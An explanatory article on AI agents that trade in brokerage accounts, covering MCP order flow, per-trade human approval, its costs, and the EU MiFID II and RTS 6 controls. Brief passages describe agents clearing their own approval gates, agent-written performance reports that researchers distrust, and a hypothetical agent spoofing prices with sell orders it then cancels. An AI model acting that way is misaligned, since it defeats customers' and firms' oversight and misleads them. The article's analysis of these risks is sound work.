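# AI agents that trade and pay: human approval, reversibility, and the EU and US rules

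## How an AI agent's order reaches the market

An AI trading agent is software, built on a language model or another learned model, that chooses trades and can send the orders itself. Several US retail brokers opened their customers' accounts to such agents in 2026. Robinhood (2026) announced its service on 27 May, at first for shares only, together with a virtual credit card that an agent can use up to a limit the customer sets. By September, 7 of the 14 brokers in one industry review ran their own servers for agents to connect to, according to *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), a survey of agents that trade options. Neil McDonald, who runs the US arm of the broker Moomoo, expects agents to execute about 20% of his firm's trading volume by the end of the year. His estimate, which is about his own product, appeared in a Wall Street Journal report carried by the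 Hindustan Times.

Some of these agents ask the customer before each trade, and people disagree about whether all of them should have to. Tracing the path of a single order makes the dispute easier to follow, because a person can step in at only some points along it.

### Reading the instruction

A customer who types "buy Acme if it dips" leaves out most of what an order needs. The customer hasn't specified how far the price must fall, whether to measure the fall from yesterday's close, this week's high or the price the customer last paid, how many shares to buy, or whether to buy once or at every dip. The customer also hasn't chosen between a market order, which takes the best price on offer, and a limit order, which sets the highest price the buyer will pay. One of the sample instructions in Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* is more specific (buy $100 of a stock every time it falls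 2% or more in a day), but it doesn't cap the number of purchases during a long decline.

With an older, rule-based algorithm, a person answers all of these questions before the program runs. For example, the programmer might write a rule that sends a limit order for 20 shares if the last price is at or below 98% of the previous close. The same prices produce the same order every time, even if the rule is bad. Professional investors have used such programs for many years. MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities markets, calls trading algorithmic when a computer algorithm determines order parameters such as timing, price or quantity with limited or no human intervention. This definition doesn't depend on how the algorithm was built.

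An agent built on a language model decides for itself how to fill gaps in its instructions. Greg Ruppert is an executive vice president at FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. His *Emerging Trend in GenAI* describes AI agents as systems that plan and act "without predefined rules or logic programming". He adds that they lack a human employee's tacit knowledge and may lack the predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. Such agents let customers ask for things that nobody would want to write out as rules. The Journal's report, for example, mentions agents that watch the president's social-media posts for market signals.

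The two kinds overlap. One investor in that report has an agent score large options trades by several factors and then check the best candidate against a fixed list of criteria before buying. If a customer specifies the dip, the amount and the limit price, an agent has little to interpret.

An agent may also respond differently to the same input. A language model writes its answer one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment by probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely fragment, but *AlphaForgeBench* (2026), a benchmark of trading strategies designed by language models, notes that two runs can still differ. Tiny rounding differences in the arithmetic can cause this, as can noise in models that route each fragment through only part of the network. In trading, the differences can grow,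 because an agent that bought on Monday faces a different decision on Tuesday from one that didn't.

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) measured how often models change their trades when shown the same market situation again. They work at a laboratory that runs its own fleets of crypto-trading agents, and they gave several models each recorded situation three times, at a temperature of 0.6. Claude Fable 5 changed what it chose to trade, or whether to buy or sell it, in 35% of cases, and two Qwen models did so in roughly 90 to 95%. Removing the option of doing nothing probably raised these figures, because a model with no strong view still had to name a trade. A changed choice is also not necessarily wrong. The strategies were worded loosely enough that several trades could satisfy them, and the choices that varied did no worse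 than those that stayed the same. Still, someone who sees an agent handle a dip sensibly in a trial run can't assume that it will do the same at the next identical dip.

The choice of security also depends on what the surrounding software shows the model. Agents in one of the laboratory's fleets saw a short list of the day's biggest movers, with room for three gainers. They bought the third-ranked gainer about 1.75 times as often as the fourth-ranked, which was otherwise similar but not on the list. Customers could also set a slider for how often their agent should trade. Agents in one fleet followed the slider over the customer's written strategy, while those in the other routinely did the reverse. Most of the accounts behind the list finding held simulated money, and all of them traded crypto derivatives, so the numbers may not carry over to shares. But with shares too, whoever designs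 the agent's screen and settings probably influences each order.

### Connecting to the brokerage account

To act on its reading of "dips", the agent needs current prices and a way to send orders. Most agents get both through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside software. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presented it as a replacement for the separate connection developers had to build for every data source. The Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, distinguishes three participants. The host is the application the customer talks to, such as Claude Desktop. The server, which in this case belongs to the broker, provides data and actions. The client is a connector inside the host that maintains the link to one server.

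A Robinhood customer can connect an AI agent in a few minutes by giving the AI application the address of the broker's server, logging in and opening a dedicated account. The agent can then read the positions, balances and order history in all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, but it can trade only in the dedicated one.

The server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its inputs. The model reads the list, picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The client sends the call, and the server carries it out and returns a result, which is added to the text the model reads next. Wang and Saxena describe this as a loop of observing, reasoning and acting. A schedule or a trigger usually starts the loop. In one of Barton and colleagues' two fleets, each agent ran about every five minutes. In the other, the agents ran at set intervals, from 15 minutes to four hours,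 or on triggers they had created themselves, and could miss a price dip that began and ended between runs.

Suppose Acme closed yesterday at $50. The agent starts running at 10:15 and calls the quote tool, which returns $48.90. It interprets the 2.2% fall as a temporary dip. Using tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, it checks the available cash, confirms that the stock is tradable, and decides to buy 20 shares with a limit of $49. It then calls `review_equity_order`, which simulates the order and returns any warnings, and finally `place_equity_order`, which sends it.

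A person can step in just before that last call, though the protocol doesn't guarantee it. The official Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and states that a human able to deny tool calls "SHOULD" always be in the loop. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation and "MUST" a requirement. The specification also leaves the form of user interaction open. The host application can show the order and wait for a click, or the broker's server can hold the call until it receives approval. Model Context Protocol (2026), the announcement of the current version, describes how a server can reply that it needs further input, such as a confirmation, after which the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

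It matters whether the host application or the broker asks the customer to approve an order. When the host application handles the approval, the broker receives much the same call whether or not a person has read the order. A preview does not replace approval, because the warnings from a simulated order go back to the agent, and the customer sees them only if the application displays them. The broker tastytrade requires a token from a dry run before it accepts an agent's order, but the same agent obtains the token and uses it within 60 seconds. Wang and Saxena note that this check confirms only that two calls by one agent agree. Robinhood tells customers that an agent can trade without their confirmation if they have instructed it not to ask, while on its product page *Put institutional power to work* it offers approval of each trade as the default setting.

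### From the broker to settlement

Once the call goes through, the broker receives the order and first runs pre-trade controls, which are automatic checks on its price, size, value or frequency. US rules require brokers with market access to run such checks before an order reaches an exchange. Some are hard blocks, which stop the order with no override, while others are soft blocks, which give a warning and let a person at the firm decide whether the order goes through. Investment firms add limits on the whole portfolio. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the research, gives the example of a 10% cap on any single stock. Another example is a limit on value at risk, the loss that a portfolio should stay within on, say, 99 days out of 100. Some prototypes use a language model to turn a firm's written policy into limits of this kind. *Agentic Trading* objects that this translation introduces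 chance into a layer of controls that people expect to behave identically each time.

The broker then decides where to send the order. *Executing an Order*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explains that customers who trade online don't have a direct connection to the market, though they often believe they do. The broker may choose the exchange that lists the stock, another exchange, a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at prices it quotes publicly) or an electronic network that matches buyers with sellers. It may also sell the shares from its own inventory. Some market makers pay brokers for sending them orders, but brokers have a duty of best execution, which requires them to seek the best terms reasonably available to their customers.

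These steps usually take very little time, but prices move meanwhile. If Acme has climbed back to $49.30 when the order arrives, the $49 limit keeps it from executing. The order waits, and the customer or the agent can still cancel it. A market order would have gone through at about $49.30, more than the customer wanted to pay. Waiting for approval adds to the delay. If the customer doesn't look at the phone for 20 minutes, the price the agent used will be 20 minutes old when the customer approves the order.

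When a seller meets the order's terms, the order executes in whole or in part, which traders call a fill. Clearing then establishes what each side owes the other, often through a separate firm. For example, Robinhood Financial takes the customer's order and a sister company, Robinhood Securities, clears it. Settlement, the final exchange of shares and money, normally takes place one business day after the trade in the United States. The customer has no right to cancel the purchase in the meantime. They can sell the shares, but that is a new trade at a new price, and exchanges cancel executed trades only in narrow circumstances.

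### Three degrees of supervision

The strictest arrangement is per-trade approval, also called a human gate, in which no order goes to market until a person has accepted it. The customer sees "buy 20 Acme, limit $49" and can refuse, or notice that the agent has misunderstood what "dips" meant.

Under live monitoring, the agent trades without asking for approval while a person watches and can stop it. Robinhood sends customers a push notification for every trade and lets them disconnect the agent at any time, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. Trading firms have a stronger tool, the kill function, which cancels all of a firm's or an algorithm's unexecuted orders at once. Neither can undo a trade that has already been executed. The notification arrives after the trade, so it only helps the customer prevent later ones. Robinhood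 acknowledges in its risk disclosure that AI-driven strategies may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

Review afterwards is the loosest degree of human oversight. A person goes through the record at the end of the day or week, then rewrites the instruction, tightens the limits or withdraws the agent's access. The reliability of this review depends heavily on who wrote the record. One Robinhood customer in the Journal's report has an agent write the weekly performance summary for a portfolio that other agents help to run. Barton and colleagues, after several retractions of their own, refuse to rely on the profits agents report and reconstruct results from the fills. A customer can do something similar by reading the broker's order history.

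These degrees are less distinct in shipped products. Wang and Saxena grade autonomy on a five-step scale, from systems that only advise to systems with no human gate. The step just below full autonomy covers systems whose gate doesn't bind, because the agent can clear it, a documented setting removes it, or it is off by default. Of the 26 options-trading systems they scored, 17 can execute trades with no mandatory human step. They picked 9 of the 26 to illustrate unusual designs and judged all of them on public documents and code, without watching customers use them, so the result isn't an estimate for the whole market. It does show that builders commonly treat the human gate as optional. FINRA lists agents acting without human validation and approval among the technology's risks, though Ruppert's post states that it creates no new legal requirement.

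### Four views on how to supervise

The debate includes four positions, and a broker could combine parts of several. For instance, it could set automatic limits on every order and ask for approval only above a certain amount.

- A person should approve every trade before it goes to market.
- The firm should answer for automated controls that bind every order, and no person need approve each one.
- The customer, who bears the losses, should decide whether the agent has to ask.
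- An agent should start under close supervision and narrow limits, and gain autonomy in stages as its record justifies it.

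## The case for a person approving every trade

One reason to have a person approve every trade is that nobody can recall a filled order at will. Revoking the agent's access may not stop its open orders either. Interactive Brokers' *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, a product page from a large US broker, warns that doing so doesn't automatically cancel orders that are pending or partly filled.

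The agent may also have misread a vague word such as "dips", and the words customers use for their goals are even vaguer. Realtid's *Nu kommer framtidens börshandel*, a Swedish article that draws on CNBC's reporting, mentions "high risk" and "aggressive growth" as phrases with several possible meanings. One customer who asks for high risk may want a fund of small technology companies, while another may want half the account in a single stock. Interactive Brokers lists orders that the client did not intend among the material risks of autonomous trading. A request for approval gives the customer a specific order to check. Even a customer who couldn't have defined "high risk" in advance can usually tell that they didn't mean 400 shares of a company they have never heard of.

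A mistake is hard to catch later because an agent can send several orders in the time a customer takes to read one notification. Interactive Brokers deliberately slows the orders that agents submit. Bitpanda, an Austrian platform for crypto and securities, limits the rate of requests on its service for active traders so that one misunderstood prompt can't set off a runaway loop. Slower orders leave more time to react, but only if someone is watching, and the broker may not be. Scalable Capital, a Munich bank, tells customers on its product page, *MCP & CLI for AI agents*, that it does not review or monitor their agents. If the customer doesn't approve the order either, it can reach the market without anyone having read it.

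Automatic controls would stop some of these orders. A size limit can catch an agent that tries to buy 2,000 shares instead of 20. But controls can miss a bad order if its size and price look normal. Suppose a customer needs the money in the account for a house deposit in March, and the agent puts $2,000 of it into a biotechnology company that is awaiting a trial result. The order is within every limit and the price is fair, but it is a mistake because of what the money is for. The customer is the person most likely to notice that.

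Language models can also be good at predicting the market's direction but poor at deciding how much to bet. Hong (2026), in *A major German bank just let Claude and ChatGPT trade for customers*, describes an experiment by the investment firm Elm Wealth. Jerry Bell, Victor Haghani and James White gave four models old front pages of the Wall Street Journal, withheld what the markets did next, and had them place simulated trades. Over roughly 200 sessions, Claude beat human players 76% of the time and ChatGPT beat them 63% of the time, mostly because the models predicted the market's direction well. The models understood the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to stake at given odds, but struggled to apply that kind of discipline when they traded. Their average positions in stocks were 7 to 12 times their capital. At 12 times, a move of just over 8% in the wrong direction wipes out all the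 capital, and the US market has moved by more than 9% on seven days since 2000.

This experiment only partly supports the case for approval. A simple cap on borrowing would have stopped a twelvefold position without human involvement. A customer who is worse than Claude at predicting the market might also refuse good trades. The customer's advantage as a reviewer is mostly that they know their own circumstances, such as the house deposit.

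### Firms that build this way

Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents* counts at least ten retail brokers and platform vendors that connected AI agents to live customer accounts in the first half of 2026. Several firms ask the customer to approve orders, but their designs differ in whether an agent could place one without approval.

When Interactive Brokers opened accounts to Claude in June, it required clients to approve every order manually (Chmiel, 2026, *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude, Letting AI Draft Trades*). The agent writes an instruction, which appears in a separate tab on the broker's platform, and the client reviews it there and submits it as an order. The company calls this a "human-in-the-middle" design in a release carried by FF News. In October the broker added a second mode in which eligible clients can let an agent trade a separate pot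 of money without asking. The approval tab remains the standard arrangement, but Interactive Brokers warns that clients who link a browser-based agent give it full control of their account. Such an agent could presumably press the approval button itself.

Ledger makes devices that hold the keys to crypto wallets. The agent prepares a transaction without access to the keys, and the owner approves or rejects it on the device, which Ledger calls "the final gate".

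Scalable Capital has more than a million customers and opened its platform to AI assistants in August. According to its announcement (Scalable Capital, 2026), customers approve trades and savings plans before execution. Before each securities transaction, the bank provides cost information or a key information document (a short summary of a product's risks and costs) under an individual reference, and someone must explicitly confirm it. Customers also complete two-factor authentication when they connect and at regular intervals afterwards. This establishes who authorised the agent and is separate from the approval of each order. The announcement leaves open whether customers give that approval in Scalable's own app or through the AI application. If they give it through the AI application, the safeguard depends partly on software that Scalable describes as outside its control. In either case,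 agents can't deposit or withdraw money, and customers can restrict them to reading the account.

Podium Markets AI, a start-up, has built an assistant called Ivy that analyses a customer's portfolios at several brokers and proposes investments to suit their savings goals and appetite for risk. Realtid reports that the customer still has to approve each purchase and sale.

Bitpanda's design is harder to classify. To trade, an agent first calls `request_for_quote`, which returns a price, a fee and the expected costs, and then calls `accept_quote`. In the tools' descriptions, which the model reads and is supposed to follow, Bitpanda tells it to show the customer the cost tables, and for some funds to present a link to the key information document before the customer accepts. The agent can call both tools itself, so if the AI application doesn't ask the customer for a decision between the two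 calls, the agent can accept the quote without waiting for one.

Bitpanda's descriptions of the service reflect this ambiguity. Its help page says that the assistant executes trades only when customers confirm them. Its technical guide, *MCP Server*, states that an access key with permission to trade lets the agent execute trades on the customer's behalf. The launch announcement, Bitpanda (2026), partly reconciles the two by explaining that customers can either authorise an individual order or consent in advance to later ones.

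A customer who consents in advance gives up approving each of those orders and relies on rules instead. Bitpanda lets customers set daily limits for each access key, for example €100 of purchases and €100 of sales. Its servers enforce these limits even if the agent malfunctions or someone feeds it a malicious instruction. Nobody can change or remove a key's limits once they are set, so a customer who wants different ones has to create a new key. But setting limits is optional, and if a customer sets none and their AI application doesn't ask for confirmation, they have neither safeguard.

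### What approval costs

Even someone who accepts every step of the argument might find that approval costs more than it saves. It pays when

**p × c × L > h + d**

Here p is the chance that an order is bad, c is the chance that the reviewer catches a bad order, and L is the loss the customer can't recover after a bad order fills. On the right side, h is the value of the reviewer's time and d is the expected cost of the delay. The benefit on the left comes only from the few orders that are bad and get caught, while the customer bears the costs on the right for every order.

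Suppose a retail customer's agent places a $2,000 order. If 1% of the agent's orders are bad, the customer catches half of those, and each one that gets through causes a permanent $400 loss, then approval is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × $400, or $2 per order. If the customer values their time at $30 an hour and spends 20 seconds on the review, h is about 17 cents. Approval is therefore worthwhile unless the delay worsens the price by more than $1.83 on average, or roughly 0.09% of the order.

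Waiting for a person to approve each trade probably doesn't hurt a long-term investor's returns. The price can move either way before the customer responds, and over many orders the gains and losses should roughly cancel out. An agent that trades on news in the minutes after it breaks is worse off, because other traders will usually have moved the price against it by the time the customer responds. Matt Chancey, a financial adviser quoted in The Daily Upside's *Robinhood's New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors*, argues that execution speed has never been the constraint on professional portfolio management, since the work happens before the trade. If he's right, the loss from waiting is small for most of the investing that advisers do.

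The result depends heavily on L. A loss of $400 is a fifth of the order, which is plausible if the customer discovers the mistake weeks later. If the customer instead sees a notification the same afternoon and sells the unwanted shares at a loss of $20, approval would have been worth only 10 cents, less than the value of the 20 seconds it took. The case for approval is therefore stronger for securities that are hard to resell and for customers who rarely check their accounts, although people who ignore notifications may not read approval requests carefully either.

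The formula omits the profit lost when a reviewer rejects a good order. In the Elm Wealth experiment, the better models out-traded most of the humans, so this loss could be substantial for a customer who second-guesses the agent's view of the market. It is smaller for a customer who rejects only orders that don't match the instruction.

A market maker would need far more review time. If it sent 10,000 orders a day, again as an illustration, reviewing each for ten seconds would take almost 28 hours. The firm could still hire enough people. The regular session on US exchanges lasts six and a half hours, so five reviewers working without a pause could check every order. At $60 an hour, each review would cost about 17 cents, the same as in the retail example.

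The delay is a much bigger problem. A market maker earns the small gap between its buying and selling prices, and it has to adjust its quotes whenever the market moves. If a person takes ten seconds to approve each new quote, faster traders will trade against the old ones. A trade against a 100-share quote that is two cents out of date loses the market maker $2, which is all that approval was worth on the retail order. Reviewers also wouldn't catch much by looking at one order among 10,000, because a faulty market-making algorithm tends to show up in the pattern of its orders, for example when it keeps buying and never sells.

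### Which trades the argument covers

The case for approval is strongest for people who trade occasionally and don't need to trade faster than others. That describes many retail customers today. Realtid gives the example of a private investor who trades a couple of times a month. At 20 seconds per order, that investor would spend about eight minutes a year on approvals. Professionals also make some decisions like this. If a fund manager's agent proposes moving 5% of a portfolio into one company, the possible loss far outweighs the time and effort of a careful review.

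The case for approving every trade doesn't extend to market making and other high-speed trading, where supervision has to come from limits and monitoring. In slower trading, a person can often approve a plan instead of each order under it. A pension fund that sells a large holding in hundreds of small pieces can have someone approve the total and the lowest acceptable price, then leave the timing to an algorithm. Similarly, a customer who approves one of Scalable's savings plans agrees to a series of regular purchases. This works because the plan fixes what the software will buy or sell. If a person approved "buy the dips" once, the agent would have to interpret the phrase again every time.

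Orders meant to limit a loss need similar treatment. Interactive Brokers gives a sample instruction for the agent to close any stock position that falls 15% below what the client paid. If the agent had to get the client's approval first, the price could fall much further while it waited. The client can avoid this by approving an ordinary stop order in advance. The broker then sells once the price reaches a set level, and the agent makes no decision.

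Agents may also lead people to trade more often. Analysts cited by Realtid expect that an investor who now trades twice a month could make many trades a day through an agent. Brokers have a reason to encourage this. Chancey points out that Robinhood makes money when it executes trades. Approving fifty orders a day at 20 seconds each would take about 17 minutes every trading day, and the customer would have to be available whenever the agent proposed a trade. The main objection to requiring approval is that a person facing so many requests may start to accept them by reflex, and the chance of catching a bad order would then fall towards zero.

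## What MiFID II requires: controls on the algorithm and a responsible firm

If customers start approving trades by reflex, other safeguards have to stop the bad ones. Under EU law, that is mostly the job of investment firms. A firm that trades by algorithm must limit what its systems can do, monitor them while they run, and answer to a regulator if they go wrong. MiFID II and the detailed rules under it do not require a person to approve each order, so current law is close to the view that the firm should be accountable for automated controls.

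MiFID II is a directive, so member states write it into national law and national authorities enforce it. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, works to keep those authorities consistent. *Article 4 Definitions*, ESMA's online copy of the directive's definitions, describes algorithmic trading in terms of the order parameters that an algorithm determines. These include whether to place an order, its timing, price and quantity, and what to do with it after submission. The definition excludes systems that only route orders to a venue, confirm them or process completed trades.

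The main duty is in Article 17, which requires a firm that trades by algorithm to have effective systems and risk controls. These must keep its trading systems resilient, keep its trading within suitable limits, and prevent erroneous orders and anything else that could contribute to a disorderly market. The firm must also tell its national regulator and the trading venue's regulator that it trades by algorithm. Its national regulator can then ask at any time for details of its strategies, limits and tests.

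Article 17 leaves the details to RTS 6, a *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 19 July 2016 that applies directly in every member state. In 2024 ESMA and the national authorities examined how firms applied the pre-trade controls it requires. Most firms had such controls, but their practices differed and were not always robust. ESMA followed up on 26 February 2026 with a supervisory briefing, which it describes as a non-binding tool for national authorities (ESMA, 2026). But the law firm CMS, in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

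### Suggesting, approving and sending

If an investment firm that trades with its own money gives one of its traders an AI agent, the firm may be trading by algorithm, depending on which decisions are left to the agent.

Suppose an agent only reports that Acme looks cheap, and a trader decides whether to buy, how many shares and at what price. ESMA confirmed in *Algorithmic trading* (2017), a published answer to a question about such tools, that this is not algorithmic trading as long as the execution is not algorithmic either. If the trader uses software that splits the purchase into small orders, the firm is engaged in algorithmic trading.

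A suggestion can also be so complete that the trader has nothing left to decide. If the agent writes "buy 2,000 Acme now, limit $49" and the trader copies this into an order form, the agent has chosen the timing, price and quantity. ESMA excludes purely informative tools from the rules because they don't determine any of an order's parameters, so an agent whose figures the trader copies unchanged probably doesn't qualify for the exclusion.

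If the agent fills in the order form itself and the trader clicks "approve" on each order, ESMA still considers this algorithmic trading, because a computer determined the price and quantity. The definition requires "limited or no human intervention", but ESMA reads it as excluding a firm only if people determine all of the parameters.

ESMA's reading is open to challenge, but two other passages of the law support it. The objection is that a trader who checks each order against her own research and rejects a third of them intervenes more than a little, and that the words about human intervention hardly matter if a single computer-chosen parameter is enough. The first supporting passage is the definition of high-frequency trading, which directly follows that of algorithmic trading in Article 4 and covers only systems that act "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". The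 drafters evidently could have made approval of each order decisive in the general definition too, but they didn't. The second is in RTS 6, which exempts from its testing requirements algorithms that only make investment decisions and leave people to execute the orders by non-automated means. This exemption would be largely pointless if human execution already took a firm outside the rules.

A firm that has a person approve every order should therefore still expect to need all the other controls. Approval could keep the firm out of the high-frequency category, which brings extra record-keeping. But that category also requires very fast connections and a high rate of messages, so an agent that acts every few minutes is unlikely to fall into it anyway.

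A firm whose agent sends orders without asking for approval is clearly trading by algorithm, and it owes the same basic duties as a firm whose trader clicks "approve". EU law thus distinguishes between a person who decides on an order and one who only accepts it, which makes human approval optional for the firm.

### Governance and the people who must understand the algorithm

RTS 6 first requires a firm to set out who is accountable for each trading algorithm and who approves its development, deployment and later changes. The firm must also separate its trading desks from risk control and compliance, so that nobody can conceal unauthorised trading. Before an algorithm goes live, a person designated by senior management must authorise it, after tests and under preset limits. The human approval required at this stage is for the algorithm as a whole rather than for each trade it makes.

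Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the algorithms work, and they must stay in continuous contact with colleagues who know the technical details. Risk and compliance staff also need enough authority to challenge the traders. ESMA concludes from the requirement of general understanding that algorithms should be explainable and that a firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. The law firm Linklaters' summary, *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*, identifies this and the annual self-assessment as the two provisions that firms can use to demonstrate their control of AI.

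If a rule-based algorithm buys Acme because the price fell below 98% of the previous close, anyone can check that reason in the code. A language model can also give a reason for a trade, but that reason is more text from the same model and may not describe what produced the order. Barton and colleagues found that models often choose a different trade when shown the same situation again, so an explanation of Monday's order may not predict Tuesday's. ESMA sets no test for how good an explanation has to be. A firm could perhaps satisfy a supervisor by explaining what information the agent receives, which tools it can use and which limits bind it, without claiming to know why it preferred one stock to another.

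Many firms will build their agents on a model rented from an AI company. Under RTS 6 the firm remains fully responsible for software it buys or outsources, and it must know enough about that software to comply. ESMA expects the contract to give the firm access to data, records and test documents, and the power to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. In ESMA's example of a supplier outside the EU that is not authorised as an investment firm there, the EU firm alone is responsible.

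The firm can easily suspend the agent by cutting its connection to the market, but getting test documents for a general-purpose model could be harder. If a firm can't meet a technical requirement itself, ESMA lets it rely on a supplier's contractual promise to meet it. The regulator will still hold the firm responsible if the supplier breaks that promise.

### Stopping orders and looking for manipulation

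RTS 6 requires a firm to have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all connected venues. The firm must know which algorithm, and which trader or client, is behind each order. If ten agents sent their orders under one label, the firm couldn't cancel the faulty agent's orders without also cancelling those of the other nine. Compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or always be able to reach someone who does.

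After a shutdown, the firm still holds whatever the agent has bought. The shutdown can also leave the firm worse off for a while, for example if the kill function cancels an order meant to hedge one of those purchases. The firm's continuity plan therefore has to cover how it will manage the remaining positions and orders, and the shutdown must not create disorderly trading.

The firm must also look for market manipulation. Article 17 requires controls that prevent anyone from using the firm's trading systems for a purpose contrary to the EU's Market Abuse Regulation. Under RTS 6, an automated surveillance system must cover all the firm's orders and transactions, including its clients', and must normally be able to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day. Staff investigate the alerts, and the compliance department reports suspicious orders to the authorities.

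Surveillance can catch problems that approving individual orders would miss. Suppose an agent finds that it can buy Acme shares at a better price by first placing several large sell orders, which push the price down, and cancelling them once it has bought. Each order has a normal size and price, so a person who approves them one at a time might see nothing wrong. A system that can replay the whole day's orders is more likely to find the pattern, though it may not do so until the next morning.

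### Five controls on every order

ESMA counts five types of pre-trade control in Article 15 of RTS 6. In principle, a firm needs all five for each financial instrument it trades by algorithm, and it can't rely only on the trading venue's checks. The table adds an invented example of each, for an agent told to buy Acme shares on dips, at about $49.

| Control | What it stops | A mistake it could catch |
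|---|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders outside a set price range for that instrument | The agent enters a limit of $490 |
| Maximum order value | Orders worth an uncommonly large amount | It orders 20,000 shares, worth $980,000, when it meant 20 |
| Maximum order volume | Orders for an uncommonly large number of shares | It picks the wrong stock and orders 500,000 shares at one cent each, worth only $5,000 |
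| Maximum message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders | It changes its limit price 50 times a second |
| Repeated execution throttle | A strategy that has run more than a preset number of times | It keeps buying throughout a long decline |

RTS 6 requires a throttle that switches the trading system off after a preset number of executions, until a designated member of staff turns it on again. This matters most for an instruction such as "buy the dips", which doesn't say when to stop. RTS 6 also requires limits on market and credit risk, based on factors including the firm's capital and risk tolerance.

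Firms set their own thresholds, so one firm's maximum order value can be a hundred times another's. ESMA expects a firm to base its thresholds on quantitative data and to write down its reasoning. It also expects the firm to consider the full range of trading signals its systems might act on, and whether those signals come from deterministic technology or more advanced, non-deterministic technology such as generative AI. A language-model agent could have placed quite different orders in the same market, so its past orders are an incomplete guide to how tight its limits should be.

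ESMA expects these limits to work as hard blocks, which a trader can't override, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the threshold thoroughly. Risk management and compliance should take part in any change to the threshold. A trader also may not get around the block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones. If an agent can edit its own limits, the firm has no hard block in this sense.

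Soft blocks are optional, but ESMA strongly recommends them. They give a warning at lower thresholds, and ESMA recommends that overriding it take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. That might slow down a hurried person, but an agent can do it at once without reconsidering the order, so a soft block does little if only the agent gets the warning. ESMA also wants warnings to reach the staff who monitor trading, and wants those staff to look for unusual activity when soft blocks are repeated.

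RTS 6 requires a person to authorise an individual order only when the firm wants to submit one that its own controls have blocked. The firm may do this only in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. The risk management function must verify the order, and a designated individual must authorise it. A person at the firm therefore examines a few unusual orders rather than the thousands that pass every check. Someone who reviews two such orders a week can presumably give each more attention than someone who approves fifty a day.

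### Large orders in small pieces

Limits on single orders can fail when software splits a large order. Traders call the original the parent order and the pieces child orders. Suppose a firm's parent order is to sell 10,000 shares, and its algorithm splits this into 20 child orders of 500. If a fault makes the algorithm miscount, it might send 40 child orders and sell 20,000 shares, although each child order is well within the limit.

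ESMA therefore considers checks on the child orders alone insufficient. A firm should apply its limits to the parent order and to each child order. When an automated strategy sends the child orders, the firm should also compare their running total with the size of the parent order. In the example, this check would stop the algorithm after the twentieth child order.

An AI agent's trades don't always have a parent order. An instruction to sell 10,000 shares sets a total, but "buy the dips" doesn't, so the firm has nothing to compare the running total with. It would have to rely on the throttle or on a cap on how much Acme the agent may hold. It could also require every instruction to include a total amount, giving the software a parent order to check against.

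### Live monitoring and the yearly review

RTS 6 requires staff to monitor for signs of disorderly trading in real time while the firm is sending orders, with alerts no more than five seconds after the event. ESMA reads this as requiring monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a separate risk function that doesn't report to that trader. The head of the trading desk isn't independent enough to act as the risk function, and the IT department can't do so either because it lacks the powers and tools to challenge a trader. Staff who receive an alert can cancel orders, stop one algorithm or withdraw from the market.

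Whether five seconds is fast enough depends on the agent. An agent that sends one order every five minutes will have sent only one bad order when the alert arrives, and staff will have almost five minutes to prevent the next. One that sends 20 orders a second will have sent 100. For fast software, the controls on each order therefore have to prevent most of the damage, and monitoring mainly limits how long it continues.

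Once a year the firm reviews its algorithms, its governance and its compliance with Article 17. The risk management function writes a validation report, internal audit checks it if the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any deficiencies the report identifies. ESMA asks firms to go through RTS 6 article by article and asks national authorities to check how each firm has taken its use of AI into account. The first assessment of a firm's controls is therefore largely its own. ESMA found uneven practices in 2024, after the rules had applied for several years, which is a reason to doubt that self-assessment always reveals weak controls.

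### When the customer brings the agent

All these duties fall on investment firms, which Article 4 defines as those who provide investment services to others or perform investment activities professionally. A retail customer who connects an agent to a brokerage account is therefore not an investment firm. The broker is the obvious candidate to take responsibility, but the law is unclear on whether the broker must apply RTS 6 to the agent's orders.

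There is little doubt that the rules apply when a broker offers its own agent, because the algorithm is then the broker's. The hard case is a customer who uses Claude or ChatGPT through a connection the broker provides. The broker hasn't chosen, bought or outsourced that model, so the rule about procured software doesn't obviously apply.

More broadly, if an algorithm operated by "another market participant" initiates an order, ESMA's briefing treats the entity that executes it as engaging in algorithmic trading and responsible for complying with RTS 6. If only one of the parties is an investment firm, that party is responsible. Taken literally, this covers a broker that executes orders from a customer's AI agent. But ESMA's example has one firm generating orders and another executing them, and it's unclear whether a private person using a chatbot counts as a market participant. A broker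 could also object that the briefing isn't binding.

The company whose app the customer uses may also not be the one that executes the order. In *Algorithmic trading* (2016), ESMA answered that a firm is not engaged in algorithmic trading if it only passes a client's order to another firm for execution and does no algorithmic trading of its own. Together with the 2026 briefing, this would make the executing firm responsible, though it may never have dealt with the customer and may not know that an AI agent wrote the order.

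A broker has heavier duties if it gives a client direct electronic access, which lets the client send orders straight to the trading venue under the broker's trading code. Article 17 makes the broker responsible for ensuring that the client complies with MiFID II and the venue's rules, and it prohibits such access without proper controls. The broker must run its own pre-trade controls on the client's orders, and only the broker may change the limits. If the client isn't an investment firm, ESMA holds the broker solely responsible for the client's compliance.

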